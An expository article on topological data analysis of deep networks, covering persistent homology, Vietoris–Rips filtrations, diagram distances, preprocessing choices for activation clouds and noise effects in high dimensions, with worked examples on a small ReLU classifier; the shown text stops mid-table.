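# Topological data analysis of deep networks: activation spaces, decision boundaries and prediction confidence

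## The topological tools and the parts of a network they measure

Topological data analysis is a family of methods that describe the shape of a set of data points, mainly by counting its separate pieces, loops and hollows. Stretching or bending a shape can change its lengths and angles but not these counts. Since about 2017, researchers have applied the methods to artificial neural networks, the layered functions behind most current AI systems, to describe what training has produced inside them. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) surveys this work and identifies the two most relevant tools so far as persistent homology, which tracks the counts across scales, and Mapper, which draws a data set as a graph.

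### A small classifier

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed function to the result. This function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a given input, the values of a layer's units form the layer's activation vector. These vectors lie in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension per unit.

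Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a hidden layer of two ReLU units and two classes, A and B. The hidden units compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

The score for class A is h₁ + h₂, and the score for class B is always 0.5. The input (1, 0) has the activation vector (1, 0) and scores of 1 and 0.5, so the network picks A. It also picks A for (0, 1). For (0, 0) and (1, 1), both hidden units are zero, so it picks B.

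Most classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With scores a and b, the probability of class A is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)); with more classes, the denominator has one term for each. The softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities. It is 0.62 for the input (1, 0), 0.92 for (3, 0) and 0.9999 for (10, 0), whether or not the training data contained anything like (10, 0).

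The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Here it is the pair of parallel lines |x₁ − x₂| = 0.5, along which the confidence is exactly 0.5. Between the lines lies a single strip of class B, and outside them lie two separate regions of class A. Counting these regions already describes the classifier topologically, but it leaves out a good deal. Ballester and colleagues show an example in which outliers in the training data gave two decision regions odd protuberances and a third region an extra island. The island changes the number of components, but the protuberances don't change any count.

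### From points to a diagram

A finite set of points has no loops until the points are joined into a simplicial complex. This is a collection of simplices, which are points, edges, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts. If a simplex belongs to the collection, so do all its faces, so a triangle always comes with its three edges and three corners.

Betti numbers count the holes in such an object. β₀ is the number of connected components, β₁ the number of loops and β₂ the number of enclosed voids. A circle has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1. *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) lists (β₀, β₁, β₂) for some shapes in three dimensions: (1, 0, 1) for the surface of a sphere, (1, 1, 0) for a solid doughnut and (1, 2, 1) for the surface of a doughnut. The doughnut's surface has β₁ = 2 because one loop runs around the hole and another around the tube.

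The computation is linear algebra, usually with arithmetic modulo 2. The boundary of an edge is its two endpoints, and the boundary of a triangle is its three edges. A cycle is a combination of simplices whose boundary cancels to zero, such as a closed ring of edges. Some cycles merely outline something solid, as the edges of a filled triangle do, and these should not count as holes. Hence

βₖ = (number of independent k-dimensional cycles) − (number of independent boundaries of (k+1)-dimensional simplices).

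The Vietoris–Rips complex is the usual way to join up a point cloud. At scale t, it includes every set of points whose pairwise distances are all at most t. Naitzat and colleagues instead set the limit at 2ε, so their scales are half the usual size.

Nobody knows in advance which t is right, so persistent homology uses every value. As t grows, simplices are added and never removed, so the complexes form a nested sequence called a filtration. Each component, loop or void appears at some scale, its birth, and disappears at a later one, its death. A persistence diagram plots these (birth, death) pairs as points in the plane, and a barcode draws them as intervals. By convention, researchers treat long intervals as real features and short ones as noise. Homology in dimension 0, written H0, describes components, H1 describes loops and H2 describes voids.

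### The four corners of a unit square

The points (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) form a square. In straight-line distance, its sides have length 1 and its diagonals have length √2, about 1.41. Only three different complexes occur across all scales.

| Scale t | Simplices present | β₀ | β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ t < 1 | 4 points | 4 | 0 |
| 1 ≤ t < √2 | 4 points, 4 edges | 1 | 1 |
| t ≥ √2 | 4 points, 6 edges, 4 triangles, 1 tetrahedron | 1 | 0 |

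At scale 1 all four sides enter together. Three of them are enough to connect the points. Each merges two components, and by convention one of the two dies, so three components die at scale 1. The fourth side closes a loop, which no triangle fills because every triangle needs a diagonal. At √2 both diagonals enter, and every set of corners now meets the condition, so the four triangles and the tetrahedron enter too. Six edges on four connected points form three independent cycles. The triangles' boundaries generate all three, so β₁ falls to zero. The H0 diagram therefore contains (0, 1) three times, plus (0, ∞) for the component that never dies. The H1 diagram contains the single point (1, √2).

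*A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces* (Mémoli and Singhal, 2019) uses the same square with city-block distance, which runs along the sides and makes each diagonal 2 long. The loop then lasts from 1 to 2. Changing only the distance measure makes the loop persist more than twice as long.

A layer can remove a loop from the data by mapping distant points to the same vector. The hidden layer of the small classifier does this to this square. It sends (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the same activation vector, (0, 0), and leaves the other two corners where they were. The three remaining points are at distances 1, 1 and √2 from one another. Two components die at scale 1, and no loop ever appears, because the triangle enters at the same scale as its third edge.

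### Distances between diagrams

To compare two diagrams, one pairs their points. The gap between paired points is the difference in birth or the difference in death, whichever is larger. A point with no partner is paired with the diagonal, where birth equals death, and its gap is half its lifetime. The bottleneck distance is the largest gap under the pairing that makes this largest gap as small as possible. The q-Wasserstein distance raises every gap to the power q, adds them up and takes the q-th root, using the pairing that makes the result smallest. It includes many small differences that the bottleneck distance leaves out.

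The two versions of the square show that the choice of distance can change which points are matched. Their loops appear in the diagrams as the points (1, 1.41) and (1, 2). Matching these points to each other requires a move of 0.59, while matching both to the diagonal requires moves of 0.21 and 0.5. The bottleneck distance depends only on the largest move, so it is 0.5 and both loops are matched to the diagonal. The 1-Wasserstein distance depends on the sum of the moves, and since 0.59 is less than 0.71, the loops are matched to each other. Diagrams also lack a convenient average, so many studies first convert them into functions such as persistence landscapes.

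### Components and spanning trees

H0 can be computed with almost no topology, using Kruskal's 1956 algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the tree of least total length that connects all the points. The algorithm takes the edges between pairs of points one at a time, from shortest to longest. If an edge connects two separate components, one of them dies, and the length of the edge is its death scale. If both ends are already in the same component, H0 does not change. As *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) explains, the H0 barcode of a cloud of n points therefore has n bars, which all begin at 0. One never ends, and the other n − 1 end at the lengths of the tree's edges. When distances tie, as in the square, there may be several minimum spanning trees, but they all have the same edge lengths.

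The procedure is also single-linkage clustering, which at scale t puts two points in the same cluster if a chain of hops, each no longer than t, connects them. Mémoli and Singhal give an example with three points a, b and c, where a and b are 0.4 apart, b and c 0.6, and a and c 0.7. The clusters merge at 0.4 and 0.6, so the H0 diagram is (0, 0.4), (0, 0.6) and (0, ∞), and the distance of 0.7 does not appear in it. Statisticians knew the connection between trees and clusters well before persistent homology existed. According to *Group Invariance and Computational Sufficiency* (2018), Gower and Ross showed in 1969 how to recover the whole single-linkage hierarchy from a spanning tree.

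The tree and the hierarchy contain slightly more information than the diagram, because they record which points merged and the diagram keeps only the lengths. For example, four points in a straight line, each 1 from the next, have the same H0 diagram as the four corners of a unit square.

This matters because researchers often compute H0 alone, without loops or voids. One reason is the amount of computation required. H1 requires triangles, and 1,000 points form about 166 million triples, compared with 499,500 pairs. In the worst case, the general algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of simplices, according to Perea's *A Brief History of Persistence* (2018), though real data rarely come near that limit. H0 takes little more than sorting the distances. *TopoSteer* (2026), a method for choosing the layer at which to adjust a language model's activations, uses only H0, as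 does the detector of machine-written text in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023). *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026), on inferring which of two variables causes the other, replaces its H0 arguments throughout with elementary ones about spanning trees.

When a study of this kind reports that topology predicts something, the predictor is the edge lengths of a tree. The natural comparison is with other summaries of the same distances, such as the average distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, because if one of those predicts equally well, describing the result in topological terms adds nothing.

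### Stability and its limits

The main theoretical argument for persistence diagrams is that small changes in the data produce only small changes in the diagram. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, extend an earlier result for finite sets and prove that the bottleneck distance between two Vietoris–Rips diagrams is at most twice the Gromov–Hausdorff distance between the two data sets. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is half the largest mismatch in pairwise distances when the two sets are matched as well as possible. If every point moves by at most ε, no pairwise distance changes by more than 2ε, so the diagram moves by at most 2ε.

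In the unit square, the loop at (1, 1.41) lies 0.21 from the diagonal, so by the theorem, moving each corner by less than 0.1 cannot remove it. A Betti number at one fixed scale has no such guarantee. At t = 1, lengthening one side of the square slightly breaks the ring and takes β₁ from 1 to 0. Chazal and colleagues also note that their proof does not use the triangle inequality, so the theorem covers measures of dissimilarity that are not true distances, such as one minus a correlation.

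The theorem compares one diagram with another, but does not establish that either shows the true shape from which the points were sampled. The four corners could be a sample from a circle, a filled disc or four tight clusters, and the diagram would be the same in each case. Recovering the real Betti numbers requires a further condition on the sampling. Naitzat and colleagues cite a result by Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger for smooth shapes. If every point of the shape lies within ε/2 of a sample point, and ε is small relative to the shape's tightest bends, then the union of balls of radius ε around the sample points has the same homology as the shape. It is hard to see how anyone could verify this condition for the activations of a real network, because their shape is unknown.

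Stability also does not protect against a stray point. Adding a fifth point at the centre of the square, 0.71 from each corner, prevents the loop from ever appearing. All five points connect at scale 0.71, and when the sides enter at scale 1, so do four triangles that meet at the centre and fill the ring. This is consistent with the theorem, because the new point lies far from all the old ones, which makes the bound loose. Noise too small to notice in any one coordinate can also add up to a large displacement over thousands of them, a problem that *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) examines.

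*HOLE* (2025), which presents a method for visualising activations, stresses that a diagram also omits which labelled points form each feature. Two long bars in H0 might be two classes, or two lighting conditions that cut across the classes, and the analyst has to go back to the data to find out which.

### What researchers have measured

The tools are older than their use on networks. Leopold Vietoris introduced his complex in the 1920s. Perea traces persistence to two independent beginnings: Patrizio Frosini's size functions of 1992, for comparing shapes, and Vanessa Robins's work of 1999 on inferring the shape of a dynamical system's attractor from data. *An axiomatic treatment of Persistent Homology* (2024) points out that size functions coincide with persistent H0, which tracks connected components. Components therefore came first in this field too. In 2000 Herbert Edelsbrunner, David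 Letscher and Afra Zomorodian published a fast algorithm for a restricted class of complexes and introduced the barcode. Around 2005 Zomorodian and Gunnar Carlsson used linear algebra to extend the computation to any dimension, and in 2007 David Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and John Harer introduced the bottleneck distance and a stability theorem. Bianchini and Scarselli brought Betti numbers to neural networks in 2014, in a purely theoretical study of decision regions.

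"The topology of a neural network" can refer to several objects, and results about one need not carry over to another. The most direct is the cloud of activation vectors at one layer. A researcher feeds many inputs through the network, records that layer's activation vector for each and computes the diagram of the cloud. Each point stands for an input, and a component is a group of inputs with similar activation vectors. The diagram depends on the chosen inputs as well as on the network. Naitzat and colleagues follow all the sampled inputs of one class from layer to layer because, they argue, the path of a single image reveals little about what the network does to the class.

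In a graph of neurons, the points are the units themselves. Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, take the units of two adjacent layers and the connections between them. They divide the absolute value of each weight by the largest in the network and add the connections from strongest to weakest, so that the threshold runs from 1 down to 0. Only edges enter, so they compute H0 alone, and they describe the outcome as structurally equivalent to a maximum spanning tree. If w runs over the rescaled weights at which components merge, the neural persistence of the layer is

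(Σ (1 − w)ᵖ)^(1/p), typically with p = 2.

The neural persistence calculation uses no input data. In the small classifier, the four weights leading into the hidden layer are 1, −1, −1 and 1. All have the same absolute value, so every merger happens at w = 1 and the layer's neural persistence is zero, even though this layer removes the loop from the square. *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (Girrbach and Christensen, 2023) found that neural persistence in the later layers of deep networks is roughly equivalent to the variance of the weights. Other studies build the graph from data instead, joining two units when their activations rise and fall together over many inputs.

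The decision boundary is a surface in input space rather than a finite set of points. For the small classifier, one line of algebra describes it completely. No such description is available for an image classifier with thousands of inputs, so researchers must search for points on or near the boundary and cannot be sure they have found enough. Theoretical work can avoid this sampling. Bianchini and Scarselli derived bounds on the Betti numbers of the region that a network assigns to the positive class, and showed how the bounds depend on the activation function. Guss and Salakhutdinov extended these ideas in 2018 to a measure of the boundary's complexity.

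To study a single prediction, researchers use the graph that one input activates. This graph has the same units and connections as the network, but the strength of each connection is the signal that passes along it for that input, usually the weight multiplied by the activation of the sending unit. In the small classifier, the input (1, 0) gives strength 1 to both connections leaving x₁ and strength 0 to those leaving x₂, and the input (0, 1) does the reverse. Each input therefore has its own persistence diagram. Gebhart (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, computed H1 for such graphs on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The subgraphs corresponding to the most persistent loops differed between ordinary images and adversarial ones, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. A detector based on this difference was 98%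 accurate. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies the same kind of graph to inputs unlike those in the training data.

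## Turning activations into a point cloud and choosing a distance

Software for Vietoris–Rips persistence needs only a table of pairwise distances. To build this table from a layer of a trained network, a researcher has to choose inputs, decide which of the layer's values make up a point, scale the points and pick a distance. Each choice can add features to the persistence diagram or remove them, and published studies often differ in several of these choices.

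### Inputs

If the inputs all come from one class, the point cloud shows the shape of that class in activation space, and a loop means the class surrounds a region it does not occupy. If the inputs come from every class, H0 mostly describes how far apart the classes are once the network has separated them, and a loop may pass through several classes.

In *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*, Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021) used synthetic data in which nine discs inside a larger disc formed one class and the rest of the larger disc formed the other. They followed only the second class, whose region has nine holes, so they knew the correct β₁ at the input. For MNIST, they sampled 2,000 images from all ten digits. In the later layers, the activation vectors of each digit seemed to gather along a line from the origin. Ten rays that meet at a point form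 a connected shape with no loops, so ordinary H1 would miss this pattern. To detect it, they computed local homology. They rescaled the vectors so that their median length was 1, moved every vector longer than 1 onto the unit sphere and set all distances between points on the sphere to zero. This glues the outer ends of the rays together, and ten rays joined at both ends make nine loops.

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) compared language models at successive stages of fine-tuning. It used the same 750 prompts at every stage, so changes in the persistence diagram could not come from different inputs.

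### Activations

A fully connected layer has one obvious activation vector per input. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of an image and outputs c channels at each of n × m positions. Joining all these values into one vector keeps the spatial layout, but 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid make 65,536 coordinates, and two images of the same object in different corners can end up far apart. The channels at a single position make only 64 coordinates, which describe what the layer detects there but not where in the image it is.

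Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, tried several ways to pick the position. A random one is simplest, but it may fall on the background. For persistent homology they took the position with the longest vector in each image, where the layer responds most strongly. For Mapper graphs they also used positions that correspond mainly to foreground or mainly to background, and all positions together. Using all positions from 1,000 images with a 32 × 32 grid would produce over a million points, far too many to compute H1.

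A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. Malhotra and colleagues kept only the final token's vector, so each prompt gave one point. In the models they studied, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the final token's vector can depend on the whole prompt. The main alternative is to average the vectors over tokens. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares the two methods on continuations of 128 tokens.

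*TIPS* (2026), a method for probing and steering language models, builds each cloud from all the tokens of a single question, after reducing their dimension. Each diagram describes one prompt instead of a collection. Longer questions have more points and therefore more H0 bars, so any summary that adds up bars will tend to grow with question length.

### Centring and rescaling

Centring moves the mean of the cloud to the origin. This leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged, so the ordinary Vietoris–Rips diagram is unchanged too. But it affects measures that depend on the origin, such as local homology and the angle between two vectors.

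Rescaling matters when comparing layers, because a layer with large weights spreads its activation vectors out, and every birth and death grows in proportion. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) gives this as the reason not to compare raw Euclidean distances across layers. The usual remedy is to divide all distances in a layer by the largest, as Wheeler and colleagues did for their synthetic data. The loop formed by a square's four corners is then born at 0.71 and dies at 1, whatever the length of the sides.

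The largest distance is an unstable unit, however, because a single outlier can determine it. Adding the point (10, 0) to the four corners of the unit square raises the largest distance to 10.05, so the rescaled loop lasts only from 0.10 to 0.14. A high percentile of the distances would be less sensitive to outliers.

Dividing by one number also cannot correct a difference in scale between units. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Doing this to h₁ in the small classifier moves the activation vector of the input (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (10, 0). For the three points to which the hidden layer sends the square's corners, the H0 deaths change from 1 and 1 to 1 and 10. After division by the largest distance, they change from 0.71 and 0.71 to 0.10 and 1.00. Two networks that compute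 the same function can therefore have different diagrams. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026), a study of clouds of weight vectors, acknowledges the same problem and notes that scaling each vector to length 1 does not fully remove it. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation removes this ambiguity, but it also magnifies units that barely vary.

### Distance

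Euclidean distance is the standard choice in this field. *HOLE* considers it appropriate when the size of activations is kept within bounds, for example by batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values during training. By default, *HOLE* uses cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors), arguing that networks encode meaning mainly in the direction of an activation vector rather than its length.

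That assumption can fail. In the small classifier, the activation vectors for inputs (1, 0) and (10, 0) point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is zero, but the softmax confidence is far higher for the second input. Every input with x₁ = x₂ has the activation vector (0, 0), which has no direction.

Mahalanobis distance corrects for differences in variance between units and for correlations among them, so it would cancel the rescaling of h₁. Computing it requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which exists only if there are more points than coordinates. Otherwise, analysts have to reduce the dimension or adjust the matrix, which adds another setting to choose.

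### Number of points, highest dimension and cost

More points cover a shape better, but they also shorten the gaps between neighbours and therefore the bars in H0. Two clouds are thus comparable only if they have the same number of points. A common approach is to draw many subsamples of equal size and average the results. Malhotra and colleagues drew 64 from each cloud. Because the subsamples overlap, they are not independent observations, so the researchers entered only their average into the statistical tests. Otherwise, drawing more subsamples could make a small difference look significant.

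Computing demands limit the number of points. Finding p-dimensional holes requires simplices of dimension p + 1, and *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020) notes that n points can form C(n, p + 2) of them. For H2 (p = 2), 1,000 points can form about 41 billion tetrahedra. Doubling the number of points multiplies the number of possible triangles by about 8 and tetrahedra by about 16.

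Most studies of activations compute homology only up to H1, which describes loops. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) gives running times for noise-free shapes. Computing H1 took 12 seconds for 1,000 points on a circle and 117 seconds for 2,000. For 1,000 points on a sphere, computing loops took 1.3 seconds, and including voids (H2) raised this to an average of 4,687 seconds, or 78 minutes. The paper cites a worst-case bound that grows as n³⁽ᵖ⁺¹⁾ for n points and homology dimension p, so doubling the points could multiply the time for H1 by 64. On the circle, doubling them multiplied it by about 10.

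Malhotra and colleagues and Damrich and colleagues both used Ripser, a program that avoids part of this work by stopping at a scale called the enclosing radius. Each point has a distance to the point farthest from it, and the enclosing radius is the smallest of these distances. *Ripser* (2019) explains that beyond this scale one point is connected to all the others, so every hole is filled and the topology no longer changes. Users can also set a lower maximum scale to save memory, but this may cut off long bars.

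### Summarising the diagram

Persistence diagrams are hard to analyze statistically because they can have different numbers of points. The simplest summary is the set of Betti numbers at one scale, which Naitzat and colleagues used. These numbers are easy to interpret, but they require choosing a scale and lack the diagram's stability. A Betti curve avoids that choice by plotting the Betti number at every scale.

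Total persistence is the sum of all lifetimes. For H0, it is the length of the minimum spanning tree if the infinite bar is left out. *Persistence-Based Statistics for Detecting Structural Changes in High-Dimensional Point Clouds* (2025) studies total persistence and the longest single lifetime.

A persistence landscape keeps the whole diagram. Each bar with birth b and death d becomes a tent-shaped function,

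f(t) = max(0, min(t − b, d − t)),

which rises from zero at birth to half the lifetime at the midpoint and returns to zero at death. The first landscape function, λ₁(t), is the height of the tallest tent at t, λ₂(t) is the height of the second tallest, and so on. Researchers can average such functions point by point, which *Understanding the Power of Persistence Pairing via Permutation Test* (2020) gives as a reason for introducing landscapes. Wheeler and colleagues averaged the landscapes of 100 networks trained from different starting weights. They also defined a layer's topological complexity as the landscape's norm,

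‖λ‖ = √(Σₖ ∫ λₖ(t)² dt).

This norm is simpler than it looks. At each t, the landscape functions only sort the heights of the tents, so the sum of squares is the same as for the tents themselves. One tent contributes (d − b)³/12, and hence

‖λ‖ = √(Σ (d − b)³ / 12),

with the sum running over all bars. The norm depends only on lifetimes, not on where the bars begin. It is 0.077 for the loop of the unit square in Euclidean distance and 0.289 in city-block distance.

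Cubing the bar lengths gives long bars much more weight than total persistence does. A bar of length 1 contributes as much to the squared norm as 1,000 bars of length 0.1, whereas those short bars contribute 100 times as much as the long one to total persistence. Distances between diagrams also differ in how much short bars affect them. In tests on noisy three-dimensional images, *Denoising 3D images* (2026) found the Wasserstein distance more sensitive than the bottleneck distance to the many short bars that noise creates.

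One can also list ordinary statistics, such as means and standard deviations, of the births, deaths, midpoints and lifetimes. The 41 numbers that Malhotra and colleagues used include such statistics, along with bar counts and persistence entropy. Persistence entropy is −Σ p log p, where each p is one bar's lifetime divided by the sum of all lifetimes, and it is largest when all bars are equally long. *Topological Data Analysis for Object Data* (2018) points out that the sorted list of deaths is enough for H0.

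*A Survey of Vectorization Methods in Topological Data Analysis* (2022) compared thirteen ways of turning diagrams into vectors for classification. Simple statistics performed best in every experiment and were much faster to compute, although the ranking could change on other data sets. It is reasonable to start with them and use a more elaborate summary only if it performs better. Speed is a weaker reason to prefer them, at least over landscapes, because computing the persistent homology usually takes most of the time, according to *Discussion of 'Event History and Topological Data Analysis'* (2022).

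### A noisy circle in 50 dimensions

None of these summaries can recover a loop that isn't visible in the distances. Damrich and colleagues show how easily a loop can be hidden, using 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. They placed the circle in d-dimensional space and added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each point.

If two points were originally δ apart, the noise adds a random difference with variance 2σ² in each coordinate. The expected squared distance becomes

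δ² + 2dσ².

For d = 50 and σ = 0.25, the added term is 6.25. It is the same for every pair, so it affects short distances far more than long ones. The last column below shows the range within one standard deviation of the expected squared distance, calculated from their variance formula, 8σ²(dσ² + δ²).

| Pair of points on the circle | Distance without noise | Typical distance with noise | Usual range |
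|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 0.006 | 2.50 | 2.2–2.7 |
| A third of the way round | 1.73 | 3.04 | 2.7–3.3 |
| Opposite | 2.00 | 3.20 | 2.9–3.5 |

Without noise, the loop appears at about 0.006, when adjacent points connect, and dies at about 1.73, when triangles become large enough to span the centre. Noise moves these events to 2.5 and 3.04 if we consider only typical distances, so the loop dies at only 1.2 times the scale at which it appears. The distances also vary randomly by an amount equal to much of the remaining gap, and this variation creates spurious loops.

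In two dimensions, the same kind of noise causes errors by putting stray points in the middle of the circle, but in 50 dimensions no points lie there, so methods designed to resist outliers don't address the problem.

To measure the damage, Damrich and colleagues used the relative gap between the true holes and everything else. If a shape has m real holes and pₘ is the m-th longest lifetime, the score is

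sₘ = (pₘ − pₘ₊₁) / pₘ.

A score of 1 means that only the real holes persist, and a score near 0 means that the weakest real hole does not stand out from the other features. The score is also set to zero if no feature's death value is at least 1.25 times its birth value. Computing the score requires knowing the correct number of holes, so it suits benchmarks better than exploration.

For the circle in 50 dimensions, the score with Euclidean distance fell to zero at σ ≈ 0.2. With σ fixed at 0.25, no persistent loop appeared under Euclidean distance once d reached about 30. Resampling the data to see which loops reappear did not help. At σ = 0.2, the true loop did not reappear in any of three resamples.

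### Distances on a nearest-neighbour graph

Even when all distances look similar, a point's nearest neighbours may still tend to come from its own part of the circle. Several alternatives to Euclidean distance therefore begin with a graph that joins two points if either is among the k nearest neighbours of the other. They differ in how they measure distance along this graph.

Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path between two points through a graph that links nearby points. Naitzat and colleagues used this distance on activations. If the points lie on a circle, a single wrong edge across it creates a shortcut between the two sides, which can close the loop much too early.

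Effective resistance treats each edge as an electrical resistor of one unit and measures the resistance between two points. Many parallel routes make it low. Suppose that two points have an effective resistance of 0.1 and a stray edge joins them directly. The new resistor lowers the value only to 0.09, while the geodesic distance collapses to the length of that edge. An equivalent definition uses a walker who moves along randomly chosen edges. If Hᵢⱼ is the average number of steps from point i to point j, the effective resistance is

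(Hᵢⱼ + Hⱼᵢ) / (sum of all degrees),

where the degree of a point is its number of edges. In large graphs this quantity approaches 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, with dᵢ and dⱼ the degrees of the two points, and so carries almost no information about where they lie. Damrich and colleagues subtract this part, with a small further correction for a direct edge between the two.

Diffusion distance starts one random walker at each of the two points and compares where they are likely to be after t steps. If Pᵢ(v) is the probability that the walker from i is at point v, the distance is

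√(S · Σᵥ (Pᵢ(v) − Pⱼ(v))² / dᵥ),

where S is the sum of all degrees. Walkers from the same dense region soon have similar distributions, and one stray edge changes little because few walks cross it. The choice of t sets the scale. Damrich and colleagues proved that the corrected effective resistance is a sum of squared diffusion distances over all times except the very shortest, so it needs no t. Both measures can be zero for two distinct points, and the corrected resistance can violate the triangle inequality, which persistent homology does not need.

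Geodesic distance improved only modestly on Euclidean distance for the noisy circle. Effective resistance and diffusion distance, which the researchers call spectral because both can be written in terms of the graph's eigenvectors, kept near-perfect scores up to σ = 0.3. Scores for distance-to-measure, a method built for outliers, collapsed at σ ≈ 0.15, a lower noise level than for Euclidean distance. However, distance-to-measure did best when the researchers added outliers to a circle in two dimensions.

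The full benchmark covered twelve alternatives to Euclidean distance on five shapes: a circle, two linked circles, a circle pinched almost into a figure eight, a sphere and a torus. Spectral distances did best on all of them except the torus, where effective resistance matched Euclidean distance and diffusion distance did poorly. With more points, spectral distances did best on the torus too. The researchers reported each method at its best settings, but this did not favour the spectral distances, because they tried two settings for effective resistance and four for diffusion distance, compared with 24 for distance-to-measure.

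In tests with up to 5,000 dimensions, spectral distances found the correct topology in more than ten times as many dimensions as Euclidean distance did, but they eventually failed too. At σ = 0.125 and d = 5,000, adjacent points on the circle are typically 12.5 apart and opposite points 12.66, so the distances used to choose the nearest-neighbour graph's edges carry very little information about the circle.

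It is less clear how far the result applies to networks. Damrich and colleagues suggest using their method on activations, but their real data were gene measurements from single cells, where spectral distances scored higher than the competing methods on all six data sets. A trained network usually gives the same activation vector each time it receives the same input, so there is no measurement error to remove. The nearest equivalent is variation between inputs that is unrelated to the structure of interest, and this is seldom equally strong in all directions. If most of it lies in 20 directions of a 4,000-dimensional layer, the problem is much easier than the layer's dimension implies. Researchers can check this from the variances along the principal components, the directions in which the cloud varies most.

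### A fixed sample in ever more dimensions

Hiraoka, Imoto, Kanazawa and Liu develop a general theory of the problem in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*. They fix the number of points n, assume that the true shape occupies only s of the d coordinates, and add independent noise with variance σ² to every coordinate. As d grows, all pairwise distances approach σ√(2d), whatever the original shape.

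For H0, the bottleneck distance between the true diagram and the noisy one grows without limit, in proportion to √d. For loops and higher holes it stays bounded, even though births and deaths both drift upwards with √d. Lifetimes remain bounded, and the bottleneck distance can match any short-lived point to the diagonal with only a small penalty, so it largely misses the drift. Hiraoka and colleagues therefore also use the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of either diagram lies from the nearest point of the other, with the diagonal left out. This distance grows without limit for loops as well.

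They propose to remedy this with normalised principal component analysis, which projects the cloud onto its first s principal components and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. Both distances between the true and processed diagrams then stay bounded as d grows.

The method can keep the error bounded without recovering the shape, as the proof by Hiraoka and colleagues shows. As d grows, the principal components of the noisy data approach those of the noise alone. The expected squared distance between two processed noise points is 2s, so the diagram stays within a limited region without reflecting the original distances. Hiraoka and colleagues state that the geometric information is lost and that the method does not fully remove the problem.

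Damrich and colleagues also object that, in practice, the user has to know s. In their tests on three noisy curves, keeping too many components retained noise, and keeping too few destroyed the shape. Dividing by the standard deviation did not consistently improve on ordinary principal component analysis. With the right number of components, the approach matched effective resistance on the circle but did worse on the linked circles and the pinched circle. With 1,000 points in 50 dimensions, the tests also had enough data to estimate the main directions, which made them more favourable than the theory's setting. When there are no more points than dimensions and the points are linearly independent, as noisy ones almost always are, keeping and normalising all n − 1 components puts every pair at the same distance, whatever the data.

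### Settings to report

Small conventions can change published numbers too. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* is a good model in this respect. It excludes the infinite H0 bar from average lifetimes but counts it in Betti curves, and it assigns zero to the summaries of an empty diagram. To check an analysis of activations, a reader needs at least:

- the inputs, their classes and how the researchers selected them;
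- the layer, the positions or tokens used, and whether the values come before or after the activation function;
- any centring, rescaling or reduction in dimension;
- the distance and its parameters, such as k and t;
- the numbers of points and coordinates, and the size, number and overlap of any subsamples;
- the highest homology dimension, any maximum scale, and whether scales are distances or half-distances;
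- the exact summary, including its grid and its treatment of infinite bars and empty diagrams.

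## Measuring how topology changes from layer to layer

Naitzat and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a classifier separates classes that may be tangled together in the input by simplifying the topology of each one. A class may enter the network as many pieces with holes in them. In their account, a well-trained network merges the pieces and closes the holes until the class is one component without holes, with β₀ = 1 and every other Betti number zero. Wheeler and colleagues reported in 2021 that topological complexity does not fall steadily from layer to layer. Later studies have supported each side, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measure.

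A network can classify accurately without this kind of simplification in its hidden layers, as the small classifier shows. Its hidden layer maps one of class A's two regions to the h₁ axis beyond 0.5 and the other to the h₂ axis beyond 0.5. Class A still has two components there, but the line h₁ + h₂ = 0.5 separates it from class B. The two components merge only when the output layer adds h₁ and h₂.

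The layers in all these networks are continuous functions, which cannot split a connected piece into several. The true number of components in a class therefore cannot rise from one layer to the next, though it can fall. A layer can still create a new loop by joining the two ends of a strip.

### Data of known shape

Naitzat and colleagues built three synthetic data sets, each with two entangled classes, so that they would know the correct topology in advance. The brackets give (β₀, β₁) for the flat set D-I and (β₀, β₁, β₂) for the other two.

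| Data set | Class A | Class B | Training points | Points for homology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-I | Nine discs (9, 0) | A larger disc with nine holes, where the discs of class A sit (1, 9) | 7,800 | 2,600 |
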